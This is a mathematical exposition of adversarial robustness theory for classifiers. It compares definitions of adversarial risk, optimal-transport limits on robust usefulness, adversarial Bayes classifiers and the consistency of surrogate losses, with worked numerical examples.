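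A correlation close to the maximum guarantees a good classifier. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) studied the loss 1 − y f(x), which differs from the correlation loss only by a constant. They limited scores to between −B and B and showed that the best score is B times the Bayes classifier. For B ≥ 1, a classifier's standard risk exceeds the Bayes classifier's by at most the amount its loss exceeds the best score's.

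Dividing the 10% feature by 3 puts its values in the range −1 to 1 and gives an average loss of 1 − 0.07 = 0.93. Since the best possible loss is 0, the result of van Rooyen and colleagues guarantees only that the error is at most 93%. The actual error is 90%. A positive correlation can therefore be far too small for this guarantee to be useful.

With the losses used in practice, a few huge margins can't compensate for many mistakes as easily as they can with the loss −y f(x). The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is zero for any margin above 1, and the logistic loss falls very little as an already large margin grows. Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss, which Pydi and Jog (2019) call adversarial risk in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. This equals the corrupted-instance risk when the loss counts errors, and the negative of robust usefulness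 when the loss is −y f(x).

The average worst-case hinge loss is an upper bound on the corrupted-instance risk, because the hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the attacker makes the margin zero or negative. An average of 0.1 therefore guarantees at least 90% robust accuracy. Dividing the average worst-case logistic loss by log 2, the logistic loss at margin zero, also gives an upper bound.

These guarantees require a low loss, which minimising the loss doesn't always achieve. Suppose logistic regression fits the score wf(x) + b to the 10% feature. The loss is convex and treats the two labels symmetrically, so the best bias is 0. The best weight is positive because the feature is positively correlated with the label. The fitted classifier is therefore sgn(f), which is wrong 90% of the time. The hinge loss leads to the same classifier, with a minimum average loss of 0.93. *Towards Consistency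 in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proves that, under attack, convex margin losses also fail a standard condition for ensuring that minimising the loss minimises the corrupted-instance risk.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the correlation loss for simplicity and consider it straightforward to replace with the hinge or logistic loss. A strong penalty on the squared weights makes the losses nearly equivalent. If the penalty keeps every margin at or below 1, the hinge loss equals 1 − margin, and van Rooyen and colleagues show that it then gives the same fitted weights as the correlation loss. As the penalty grows, the weights fitted with smooth convex losses, such as the logistic loss, approach the direction of the correlation-loss weights. If every margin also stays at or below 1 under any allowed perturbation, the worst-case hinge loss is 1 minus the robust usefulness of the unscaled score.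 With weaker penalties, the hinge and logistic losses can give a feature much more or less weight than its usefulness suggests.

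## Which definition of adversarial risk do these definitions match?

Robust usefulness compares a feature with the original label y, even after the attack. If the attacker turns a 3 into a real 7, a feature that changes to match the 7 counts as wrong. Other definitions of adversarial risk in learning theory treat such cases differently, and a feature can be robust under one definition and non-robust under another.

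### Three comparisons

Let T(x) be the true label of x, and suppose for now that every possible input has exactly one. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by what they compare with the prediction C(x + δ).

| Risk | Formula | The prediction after the attack is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance | P[there is a δ in Δ(x) with C(x + δ) ≠ T(x)] | the true label of the original input |
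| Error-region | P[there is a δ in Δ(x) with C(x + δ) ≠ T(x + δ)] | the true label of the altered input |
| Prediction-change | P[there is a δ in Δ(x) with C(x + δ) ≠ C(x)] | the classifier's own earlier prediction |

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance risk "constant-in-the-ball", because a classifier is safe at x only if it predicts x's correct label throughout the ball around x. It calls the error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball", because the classifier must match T at every point of the ball. Without an attacker, both risks equal the standard risk, and the prediction-change risk is zero.

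A corrupted-instance attack succeeds if C is already wrong at x or if the attacker can change its prediction. The corrupted-instance risk is therefore at least the prediction-change risk, and exceeds it by at most the standard risk. These two adversarial risks are equal if C is right on all unaltered inputs. The corrupted-instance and error-region risks can differ only because of inputs whose true label an allowed perturbation can change.

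All three risks coincide when both conditions hold. Diochnos and colleagues call the conditions initial correctness and truth proximity. They consider both conditions reasonable in some settings, such as when images look the same to the people whose judgement defines the true label, but not in general.

Robust usefulness matches the corrupted-instance risk, and for a feature with values +1 and −1 it equals 1 minus twice this risk. The error-region analogue replaces y with the true label of the altered input:

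E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of T(x + δ) f(x + δ)].

The analogue is harder to use because an experimenter has a label for every test image but not for every altered copy, and a learning algorithm would need the true labels of points outside its training data. The original definition also works when the same x can occur with either label, in which case T doesn't exist.

### A threshold on a line

Let x be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, let the true label be T(x) = sgn(x), and let the attacker move x by up to 0.1. The classifier sgn(x) makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, but the attacker can push any input between −0.1 and 0.1 across zero. These inputs make up a tenth of the data, so the classifier's corrupted-instance risk is 0.1. As a feature, sgn(x) has usefulness 1 and robust usefulness 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. Its error-region risk is 0 because the true label changes whenever the prediction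 does, so the error-region analogue of its robust usefulness is 1.

Two other classifiers show what each risk measures.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk | Prediction-change risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sgn(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| sgn(x − 0.05) | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| always +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 |

The corrupted-instance risk is the same for the true threshold as for one that is slightly wrong. Moving the threshold to the right puts more positive inputs at risk but protects an equal number of negative ones, so every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 has a risk of 0.1.

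The error-region risk distinguishes them. A threshold at 0.001 errs on only 0.05% of inputs, but 10.05% are close enough to an error for the attacker to reach it. The risk therefore jumps from 0 to about 0.1 as soon as the threshold moves at all.

The prediction-change risk ignores the true label altogether, so it is lowest for the classifier that always predicts +1.

### What happens as the radius grows

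The true labelling, sgn(x), has a corrupted-instance risk of ε for any radius ε up to 1. Always predicting +1 has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.5 at every radius, which is lower than the true labelling's once ε exceeds 0.5. The error-region risk of always predicting +1 is (1 + ε)/2, which reaches 1 at ε = 1. At ε = 2 the attacker can move any input to any other, so a classifier that mislabels even one point between −1 and 1 has an error-region risk of 1.

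*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) describes the same pattern for strings of n bits, where the radius is the number of bits the attacker may flip. When the attacker can flip all n bits, a constant classifier minimises the corrupted-instance risk, and only the true labelling minimises the error-region risk.

For some labellings, a constant classifier has lower corrupted-instance risk than the true labelling, even when the attacker may flip only one bit. Suppose all strings are equally likely, and the true label is 1 if the first three bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. One flip can change the true labelling's prediction on the 1/8 of strings whose first three bits are all 1 and the 3/8 with exactly two 1s in those bits, so its risk is 4/8. Always predicting 0 is wrong only on the strings labelled 1, so its risk is 1/8.

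In the extreme case, parity, the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of these bits changes the label, so the true labelling has corrupted-instance risk 1. Written as +1 and −1, this labelling is a feature with usefulness 1 and robust usefulness −1. It is therefore a useful non-robust feature under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, even though it is the exact rule that generates the labels.

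Whether this matters for images depends on the dataset and the radius. Gourdeau notes that CIFAR-10 classes such as boats and dogs are generally well separated, but a small change can turn some handwritten 3s into 8s. The corrupted-instance risk suits well-separated classes, while the error-region risk is more relevant when many inputs may lie near the true boundary.

### Results that depend on the choice

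Diochnos and colleagues proved that no classifier with a small but positive standard risk can resist attack when inputs are uniformly distributed n-bit strings. For large n, flipping about 1.17√n bits is enough to raise the error-region risk from 0.01 to 0.5, for any classifier and true labelling. At n = 10,000 this is 117 bits, or 1.2% of the string. Twice as many flips raise the risk to 0.99.

The proof bounds how many strings are within a given number of bit flips of the set on which the classifier errs. By a classical theorem, the sets that grow most slowly as more flips are allowed are balls, such as the set of all strings with at most a certain number of 1s. The number of 1s in a random string of 10,000 bits is approximately normal, with mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50. The 1% of strings with the fewest 1s have at most about 4,884. About half of all strings have no more than the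 mean number of 1s, and all of these are within about 116 flips of that 1%.

The result fails under the corrupted-instance definition. Suppose the true label is −1 on this 1% of strings and +1 elsewhere, and the classifier always predicts +1. Its corrupted-instance risk is 0.01 at every radius because no perturbation changes its prediction. The error-region risk rises to 0.5 because the attacker can change the true label while the classifier keeps predicting +1. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that small perturbations can change a classifier's prediction. It also doesn't directly apply to photographs, which are far from uniformly distributed, as Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge.

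*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to every "concentrated" space, in which most points are close to any set that contains at least half the probability. Examples include high-dimensional spheres and strings whose entries are independent. Its bounds have worse constants, and it leaves open whether natural images form such a space.

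The definitions can also give different results for a classifier that an ordinary algorithm has learned. Diochnos and colleagues trained a standard learner on strings of 100 bits whose true label is 1 only if every bit on a hidden list is 1. The learner starts with all 100 bits on its own list and deletes a bit whenever a training example with label 1 has a 0 there. If the hidden list has 20 bits, only about one string in a million has the label 1. The 7,232 training examples almost never include one, so the learner keeps all 100 bits. The resulting classifier has a standard risk of about one in a million.

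A random string has about 50 zeros, so an attacker needs about 50 flips to make this classifier predict 1. But the attacker can cause an error by setting only the 20 hidden bits to 1, which takes about 10 flips. The true label is then 1, while the classifier still predicts 0. The classifier therefore appears about five times as robust under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions as under the error-region definition.

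Gourdeau and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee a low error-region risk for every data distribution from a number of random labelled examples polynomial in n. This holds even if the attacker may flip only one bit and the learner has unlimited computing power. The only exceptions are problems with one possible true labelling, or with two that differ on every string.

For example, suppose the learner knows that the true label is either the first bit or the second, but these two bits are equal in all the data. The learner can't tell from any sample which bit is the label, and a classifier that uses either bit has zero standard risk. If the attacker flips one of the two bits, the candidate labellings disagree, so any prediction on the altered string is wrong under one of them. The classifier's error-region risks under the two candidates therefore add up to at least 1, so at least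 one of these risks is 1/2 or more.

The definitions give different results if we add a third bit that always equals the first two. Flipping any single bit doesn't change the majority vote among the three, so the vote's corrupted-instance risk is 0. But if the true label is the first bit, the vote's error-region risk is 1, because the attacker can flip that bit and change the true label without changing the vote. With the bits written as +1 and −1, the vote has robust usefulness 1 and the first bit has −1. Under the error-region analogue, these two values swap.

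The impossibility theorem allows for the worst possible distribution, and Gourdeau describes the distribution used in the proof as badly behaved and quite unnatural. Under the error-region definition, some simple labellings can be learned if nearby strings have similar probabilities and the attacker can flip only a small enough number of bits.

### Counting only perturbations that keep the label

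Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, attribute the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness to perturbations that change the true label. They introduce a reference classifier g, which for images would be human vision. A perturbation δ in Δ(x) counts as adversarial for C only if

C(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x) and C(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

The adversarial risk is the probability that such a perturbation exists. Inputs on which C already disagrees with g don't count, since these are ordinary errors. In the threshold example with g = T, the adversarial risk is 0 for sgn(x) and 0.05 for sgn(x − 0.05). It is also 0 for the classifier that always predicts +1, so the adversarial risk is useful only in combination with the standard risk.

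Suggala and colleagues minimise the standard risk plus λ times the adversarial risk, where λ ≥ 0 sets the weight on robustness. They prove that if the reference classifier g is a Bayes classifier, every minimiser is also a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of λ. When the loss counts errors, this follows because g has the lowest possible standard risk and, by definition, no adversarial risk, so any classifier that achieves the same sum must also have the lowest standard risk.

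The conflict disappears largely because the definition makes the reference g perfectly robust. The choice of g matters a great deal for the data of Tsipras and colleagues, which have one reliable coordinate x₁ and 10,000 weak ones. If g is the Bayes classifier, the attack behind their Theorem 2.1 changes the reference label on about 99% of inputs, so almost none of its perturbations count.

The function g(x) = sgn(x₁) might better represent a person who can't see shifts of 0.06 in the weak coordinates. The attack never changes the value of this g, so all the perturbations count, and g is wrong on 5% of inputs. Once λ exceeds about 0.05, sgn(x₁) has a lower combined risk than the Bayes classifier, so the trade-off returns. Suggala and colleagues accept that a trade-off can occur when g isn't a Bayes classifier. They consider it reasonable to assume that g is one because people usually supply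 both the labels and the standard of robustness.

A good reference classifier doesn't guarantee that standard training finds a robust one. Suggala and colleagues analyse data in which only k of d coordinates vary and the rest are always zero. The weights on the zero coordinates don't affect accuracy, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. An ℓ∞ attacker can then change these coordinates and fool the trained classifier on at least 95% of inputs without changing the reference label. The required radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√(d − k). The zero coordinates are constant in the data, so none of them is a useful non-robust feature.

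The method also needs g's labels for points outside the dataset. A person can't label every perturbation that comes up in training, and Suggala and colleagues left the design of practical algorithms to future work. They suggested replacing the reference with a large pretrained network, but such a network may have its own weaknesses.

Their repair is unnecessary if some Bayes classifier keeps the same label within distance ε of almost every input. Under this margin condition, training against the original label y doesn't conflict with accuracy either. Suggala and colleagues simulated two squares of points separated by a gap of width 2, with 30% of the labels in each square flipped at random. The fitted linear classifiers had the lowest possible standard risk, 0.3, up to an ℓ∞ radius of 1, which is half the gap. Beyond this radius, a large λ could raise the standard risk.

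In 2019, Suggala and colleagues were unsure whether handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 satisfy the margin condition at the usual radii. They cited user studies suggesting that CIFAR-10 fails it at a larger-than-usual ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

### Letting the radius vary

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, still require a constant prediction but adjust the radius to the data. One of their examples has only two inputs, with opposite labels and closer together than the radius. The classifier that labels both correctly has corrupted-instance risk 1, and a constant classifier has 0.5. The best classifiers under the standard and corrupted-instance risks therefore disagree on half of the data.

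A single radius can also be too small in some places. Suppose the data consist of the points (−1, 0.9), (−1, 1.1), (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), and the label depends on whether the second coordinate is above 1. The horizontal line at height 1 is at least 0.1 away from every point, and the left-hand pair is too close together to allow a larger distance. A boundary that keeps this distance on the left but rises towards the right could stay about 0.5 away from the right-hand pair, but the risk with radius 0.1 would be the same for both boundaries.

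Chowdhury and Urner use what they call a margin-canonical Bayes classifier, B. Where data occur, B predicts the more likely label. Elsewhere, it predicts the label of the nearest region with data. Around each x they draw the largest ball on which B is constant, so the ball's radius is the distance from x to B's decision boundary. A classifier C incurs a loss at (x, y) if C(x) ≠ y or if C changes its prediction anywhere in that ball.

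In the threshold example this radius is |x|. The true labelling, sgn(x), has an adaptive risk of 0, so inputs near the boundary no longer add to its risk. But sgn(x − 0.05) has a risk of 0.5, the same as always predicting +1, because every positive input is either on the wrong side of the threshold or closer to it than the input's radius. A threshold at 0.001 would also have a risk of 0.5, so a small misplacement raises this risk even more than it raises the error-region risk.

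Chowdhury and Urner point out that the adaptive loss isn't technically a valid loss function, because it depends on B as well as the classifier and the labelled input. For the same reason, one can't estimate it directly from a sample. Their practical version sets the radius at each training point to a constant times the distance to the nearest training point with a different label. If the constant is at most 1/2, balls around points with different labels can't overlap. On a dense sample from the threshold example, a constant of 1/2 gives a radius of about |x|/2, and the risk of sgn(x − 0.05) falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

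In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Chowdhury and Urner (2022) also create extra training data by drawing random points from these balls. They prove that if each input has only one possible label, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest point in the enlarged dataset still approaches zero standard risk as the sample grows. They conjecture that the same holds for other consistent learners. The conclusion in their title rests on the theorem, which covers only one simple learner and doesn't bound its adaptive risk.

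*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* also traces the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to requiring predictions to stay constant. It proposes replacing that requirement with local equivariance, which lets a prediction change along with the input.

### Robust features under each definition

Each definition of risk has a corresponding version of robust usefulness. The table shows these versions for two features in the threshold example, sgn(x) and √3·x, which is x scaled to variance 1. The radius is 0.1 except in the last row, and the reference classifier is T.

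| Version | What the attacker minimises | sgn(x) | √3·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance (the original) | y f(x + δ) | 0.8 | 0.693 |
| Error-region | T(x + δ) f(x + δ) | 1 | 0.701 |
| Prediction-change | f(x) f(x + δ) | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Reference classifier | y f(x + δ), with g(x + δ) = g(x) | 1 | 0.701 |
| Adaptive radius | y f(x + δ), with \|δ\| < \|x\| | 1 | 0 |

Under the prediction-change version, a robust feature is simply a stable one, much as in the definition of Garg and colleagues.

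The adaptive version gives √3·x a value of 0 because the attacker can move every input arbitrarily close to the boundary, where this feature is zero. With half the radius, its robust usefulness would be 0.433.

The reference-classifier version is the original definition with a smaller perturbation set, because it excludes every perturbation that changes g's output. Switching to it can therefore make a non-robust feature robustly useful, but not the reverse.

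Suppose the reference g is the Bayes classifier for the data of Tsipras and colleagues, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.06. Used as a feature, this classifier has robust usefulness below −0.98 under the original definition and 0.999 under the reference version. The robust usefulness of the average of the weak coordinates rises only from −0.949 to about −0.15, because the attacker can still push this average slightly past zero without changing g, which also depends on x₁. If the reference is instead g(x) = sgn(x₁), no allowed perturbation changes g, so both features have the same robust usefulness as under the original definition and remain non-robust.

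## How robustly useful can any feature be, and can such a feature be learned?

For a given distribution and perturbation set, there is a limit to how well any feature can separate the classes under attack. One can calculate this limit without choosing a feature or a learning algorithm, but learning a feature that comes close to it can take far more data than ordinary learning. From here on, the attacker can move each input by at most ε in some norm, and the two labels are equally common unless stated otherwise.

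### Matching points across the classes

Suppose the data consist of eight equally likely points on a line. The negative points are at 0, 1, 2 and 5, the positive points are at 2.8, 4, 7 and 9, and the attacker's radius is 0.5. The points 2 and 2.8 are less than 1 apart, so the attacker can move both to 2.4. A classifier must give 2.4 a single label, which is wrong for one of them. Similarly, the attacker can move both 4 and 5 to 4.5. Every classifier therefore errs under attack on at least two of the eight points. A classifier that predicts +1 above 3 and −1 below it errs only on 2.8 and 5, so the lowest possible corrupted-instance risk is 0.25.

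Optimal transport is the general theory of such pairings. A transport plan matches the probability of one class with the probability of the other, and it may split the probability at one point among several partners. In this case, a match is free if the two points are at most 2ε apart and costs its full probability otherwise. The cheapest plan therefore leaves the smallest possible share unmatched. Pydi and Jog proved that

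lowest corrupted-instance risk = ½(1 − unmatched share).

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) obtained a similar result in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. For a feature with values +1 and −1, robust usefulness is 1 minus twice the corrupted-instance risk, so the highest possible robust usefulness is the unmatched share, which is 0.5 for the eight points.

Moving matched points to their midpoint shows that no classifier can do better. To show that a classifier can do this well, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, which states that the unmatched share is the largest value of

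P[x is in A | y = +1] − P[x is within 2ε of A | y = −1]

over all closed sets A. Given a set A, consider the classifier that predicts +1 within ε of A and −1 elsewhere. The attacker can't fool it on a positive input in A, and can fool it on a negative input only if that input is within 2ε of A. Its robust usefulness is therefore at least the difference above. For the eight points, A = {4, 7, 9} gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

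The formula agrees with the earlier example of two normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and variance 1. At ε = 0.5, points can be partners if they are at most 1 apart. Shifting the negative class right by 1 centres it at 0, and it then overlaps the positive class by 2 × 0.3085 = 0.617. The unmatched share is 0.383, which equals the robust usefulness of sgn(x), so no other feature with values +1 and −1 does better. Pairing the two classes in order from left to right would match no points, because each pair would be 2 apart.

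This limit applies to every feature whose values stay between −1 and 1. If the values stay between −B and B, the threshold argument gives a limit of B times the unmatched share. For example, tanh(x) scaled to variance 1 takes values up to 1.35, and its robust usefulness at ε = 0.5 is 0.398, slightly more than the limit of 0.383 for features between −1 and 1.

A robustly useful feature therefore exists exactly when the unmatched share is positive. Pydi and Jog proved that this share is zero exactly when one class distribution can be turned into the other without moving any probability mass farther than 2ε. For the two normal distributions, this happens once ε reaches 1.

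The data of Tsipras and colleagues, with one reliable coordinate x₁ and 10,000 weak ones, give another check. The class means of each weak coordinate are 0.06 apart, so at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 or more, shifting the weak coordinates can match positive and negative inputs that have the same x₁. If the radius is also below 1, this matches only 10% of each class, because x₁ is usually +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The unmatched share of 0.90 equals the robust usefulness of sgn(x₁), so sgn(x₁) is optimal from a radius of 0.03, half the radius that Theorem 2.1 assumes.

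If one label is more common, the rarer class can be matched with any part of the more common one. Pydi and Jog (2022) proved in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the lowest risk is then the probability of the rarer label times the share of its class that can be matched. Suppose only 10% of inputs in the example with normal distributions are positive. At ε = 0.5, 98.7% of the positive class can be matched, so the best classifier has a risk of 0.0987, compared with 0.1 for always predicting −1.

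### A small change in the data can remove the limit

Suppose every negative input is at 0 and every positive input is at 2ε. The attacker can move all of them to ε, so no feature is robustly useful and the lowest corrupted-instance risk is 1/2. If the positive inputs are at 2.001ε instead, the attacker can no longer move inputs from both classes to the same point. The highest robust usefulness then rises from 0 to 1, and the lowest risk falls to 0.

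The optimal risk is therefore discontinuous in the distribution if moving all the data a tiny distance counts as a small change, but continuous if the size of a change is the share of probability that moves, whatever the distance. Moving 1% of the probability changes every classifier's risk by at most 0.01, so the optimal risk also changes by at most 0.01.

This matters for calculations on finite datasets, where a small change in the radius or in the recorded inputs can create or remove a match. Pydi and Jog calculated the lowest adversarial risk for CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets and obtained non-zero values. At the radii where this happens, no classifier can be right on every training image under attack. But robustly useful features can still exist when the risk is between 0 and 1/2.

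### Why measurability matters

Robust usefulness is an expected value, which exists only if the worst-case value of the feature is a measurable function of x. Roughly, this means that for any given number, the set of inputs whose worst-case value is below it has a well-defined probability. Cagnetta and colleagues require f itself to be measurable, but this doesn't guarantee that the worst-case value is measurable, because the attacker chooses among infinitely many perturbations.

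The attacker can push f below t from x exactly when x is within ε of a point where f is below t. The points where the attack succeeds therefore form the set where f is below t, expanded by ε, and this expansion can make a measurable set non-measurable. The usual theory works with Borel sets, which one can build from open sets by countable operations, and Pydi and Jog showed that for every ε > 0 some Borel set has an expansion that isn't Borel.

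They solve this problem by assigning probabilities to a slightly larger family of sets, which contains the expansion of every Borel set. In ordinary n-dimensional space, expanding a Lebesgue measurable set by a ball gives another Lebesgue measurable set. Any feature someone would use in practice therefore has a well-defined worst-case value. The problem mostly affects proofs, and Pydi and Jog report that some earlier proofs were incorrect because they ignored it.

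Researchers have also defined the attack itself in several ways:

- With set expansions, the risk is the probability that x is within ε of a point where the classifier's prediction differs from y.
- With transport maps, the attacker chooses a measurable rule for each label that sends every x to one new point at most ε away.
- With couplings, the attacker may also randomise, so that inputs at the same x can go to different places.

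Pydi and Jog proved that all three definitions give the same risk for a classifier whose decision regions are Borel sets, provided that probabilities are defined on the larger family of sets. For regions that are only Lebesgue measurable, they proved this for the definitions based on set expansions and couplings, but not for the one based on transport maps.

A fourth definition uses closed expansions, which include every point whose distance from a region is at most ε, even if the attacker can't reach the region from that point. For example, if a classifier predicts +1 for x > 0, the attacker can move a negative input from −ε to 0 but no further. Only this definition counts that input as an error. The difference disappears if both classes have densities, because the affected points then have probability zero.

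An attacker who has to respect the budget only on average is stronger. Suppose the positive inputs are all at 0 and the negative inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.3 on every move, the attacker can match only the negative inputs up to 0.6, so the lowest risk is 0.3. With a limit of 0.3 on the average move in each class, the attacker can halve every negative input and spread the positive inputs evenly between 0 and 0.5. The classes are then identical and the lowest risk is 0.5. (Pydi and Jog give this example with ε = 0.75, but at that radius both attackers can force a risk of 0.5.)

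### The adversarial Bayes classifier

An adversarial Bayes classifier has the lowest possible corrupted-instance risk. Bungert and colleagues used their threshold argument to prove that such a classifier exists under mild conditions. Pydi and Jog gave another proof for n-dimensional space with any norm by treating the problem as a game, in which the classifier's designer chooses a decision region and the attacker chooses an attacked version of each class distribution. Pydi and Jog proved that neither player gains by seeing the other's choice first, and that each has an optimal choice.

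The attacker's optimal choice is a worst-case pair of distributions, and the adversarial Bayes classifier is an ordinary Bayes classifier for this pair. In the example with normal distributions and ε = 0.5, the worst-case pair has means 0.5 and −0.5, and sgn(x) is the Bayes classifier with or without the attack.

The two classifiers can also differ a great deal. Suppose both classes are normal with mean 0, with standard deviation 2 for the positive class and 1 for the negative class. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 when x is more than 1.36 from 0. The formula of Pydi and Jog raises this threshold to 2.35 for the adversarial Bayes classifier at ε = 0.5.

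| Predict +1 when the distance from 0 exceeds | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 0.323 | −0.038 |
| 2.35 | 0.222 | 0.090 |

These values are for the classifiers' outputs before centring and scaling. The ordinary Bayes classifier is a useful non-robust feature, even though a robustly useful feature exists. Someone who knew the distribution exactly but ignored the attacker could still choose the non-robust feature.

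There may be several adversarial Bayes classifiers. Some differ only in regions that no input can reach, even after an attack. For example, if one class occupies the interval from −2 to −1 and the other the interval from 1 to 2, then at ε = 0.5 the attacker can't move any input into the gap between −0.5 and 0.5, so any labelling of that gap is equally good. Others differ substantially. For normal distributions with means 1 and −1 at ε = 1.5, always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 both have the minimum risk of 1/2, while switching at zero has a risk of 0.69.

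Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, uses the phrase "unique up to degeneracy" for this distinction. Let A₁ and A₂ be the regions where two adversarial Bayes classifiers predict +1. The two classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also the +1 region of an adversarial Bayes classifier. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all pairs of adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense. This holds in the example with separated intervals, but not for the two normal distributions at ε = 1.5.

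For normal distributions with equal variances, uniqueness holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. If the means are equal and the variances differ, it holds for every ε. No comparable general method exists for distributions with more than one coordinate.

### Does minimising a surrogate loss find it?

Learning algorithms rarely minimise the corrupted-instance risk directly, because it counts errors and so has no useful slope for gradient descent. Instead, they minimise the average worst-case value of a surrogate loss φ(margin), such as the hinge or logistic loss. A loss is adversarially consistent for a distribution if driving this average to its minimum always drives the corrupted-instance risk to its minimum too.

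No convex loss has this property for every distribution. In the standard counterexample, both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius ε. Let f(x) = 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where f is −1/n. The attacker can move any input to a point with either value, and so can always cause an error. The corrupted-instance risk is therefore 1, while a constant classifier's is 1/2. But the worst margin is −1/n, so the average worst-case loss approaches φ(0) as n grows. This is the minimum for a convex loss, because the input gives no information about the label.

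Frank proved that if the data distribution has a density, a convex loss such as the hinge or logistic loss is adversarially consistent for that distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. In the example of two normal distributions with means 1 and −1, these losses are therefore adversarially consistent at ε = 0.5 but not at ε = 1.5. The theorem requires losses that approach zero as the margin grows, so it doesn't cover the correlation loss.

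The theorem also assumes that the learner can choose any measurable function. The earlier example, in which logistic regression was wrong 90% of the time, doesn't contradict it because the learner there could only scale and shift one feature. A deep network can also represent only some functions, and training may not find the best of them.

Some non-convex losses are consistent for every distribution. One example is the margin loss min(1, max(0, 1 − margin/c)), for a constant c > 0. If the two labels are equally likely at a point, a score of c gives an average loss of 1/2, whereas a score of 0 gives a loss of 1. Minimising this loss therefore discourages the scores close to zero that the counterexample relies on.

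Consistency doesn't specify how close to its minimum the surrogate loss has to be. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) bounds the excess risk, the amount by which a classifier's corrupted-instance risk exceeds the minimum, in terms of the corresponding excess loss. If some classifier has zero risk under attack, the excess risk is at most the excess loss divided by φ(0). With the hinge loss, for which φ(0) = 1, an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.01.

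A proportional bound also holds if, under the worst-case pair, the probability of the label +1 differs from 1/2 by at least a at every point. In Frank's example, the inputs are spread evenly over two intervals that are at least 2ε apart, and this probability is 1/4 in the left interval and 3/4 in the right. With a = 1/4 and the hinge loss, an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.052. The factor of about 5.2 may be larger than necessary. For the margin loss, the same theorem gives this factor for every distribution, but a separate argument reduces it to 1.

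For normal distributions no such *a* exists, because the label probability passes through 1/2. Frank's third bound applies to convex losses whenever the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, but it weakens as more attacked inputs have label probabilities near 1/2. In the example with means 1 and −1, the label probability is between 0.45 and 0.55 for 5% of inputs without an attack, 14% at ε = 0.5 and 68% at ε = 0.9.

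The third bound is also very loose. At ε = 0.5, the bound on the excess risk falls below 1 only when the excess hinge loss is below about 0.002. Frank considers one of the constants an artefact of the proof and leaves finding the best possible bound as an open problem.

### The cost of an attack when the distribution is known

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares risk under attack with the risk of the ordinary Bayes classifier. Let the adversarial excess risk of C be its corrupted-instance risk minus the Bayes classifier's standard risk. Let the ordinary excess risk be the same difference without an attack. For every classifier and distribution, the adversarial excess risk is at most

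ordinary excess risk + P[an allowed perturbation changes C's prediction],

and at least half this sum. The second term, the prediction-change risk, measures how often an input is close enough to C's decision boundary for the attacker to cross it.

The proof works with each x separately. If the attacker can't change the prediction at x, the attack adds nothing to the ordinary excess. If the attacker can change it, they can always cause an error. The Bayes classifier errs at x with probability (1 − |η(x)|)/2, where η(x) is the expected label, so the excess in this case is (1 + |η(x)|)/2, which is between 1/2 and 1.

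In the example with means 1 and −1, sgn(x) has an ordinary excess risk of 0, and 24.2% of inputs are within 0.5 of its boundary. Its adversarial excess risk is 0.309 − 0.159 = 0.150, which is between the theorem's bounds of 0.121 and 0.242.

The paper then studies how large the adversarial excess risk must be in the worst case over a class of distributions. It assumes that inputs fill the unit cube, with a density bounded above and away from zero, and that the attacker uses the ℓ2 norm. The smoothness β measures how gradually η(x) changes, and β = 1 means roughly that it changes at most in proportion to distance. The margin exponent α limits how often the label is nearly unpredictable, through the condition that P[|η(x)| ≤ t] is at most a constant times t^α. The results also require αβ ≤ d and α min(1, β) ≤ 1, where d is the number of coordinates.

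Up to constant factors, the best worst-case excess risk from n examples is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + attack term.

The attack term is ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ < 1 and ε if αβ > 1. When αβ = 1, it is ε if β ≤ 1 and ε log(e/ε) if β > 1. This term remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly, so it applies even to the best feature that exists. The first term is the usual error from learning from a sample.

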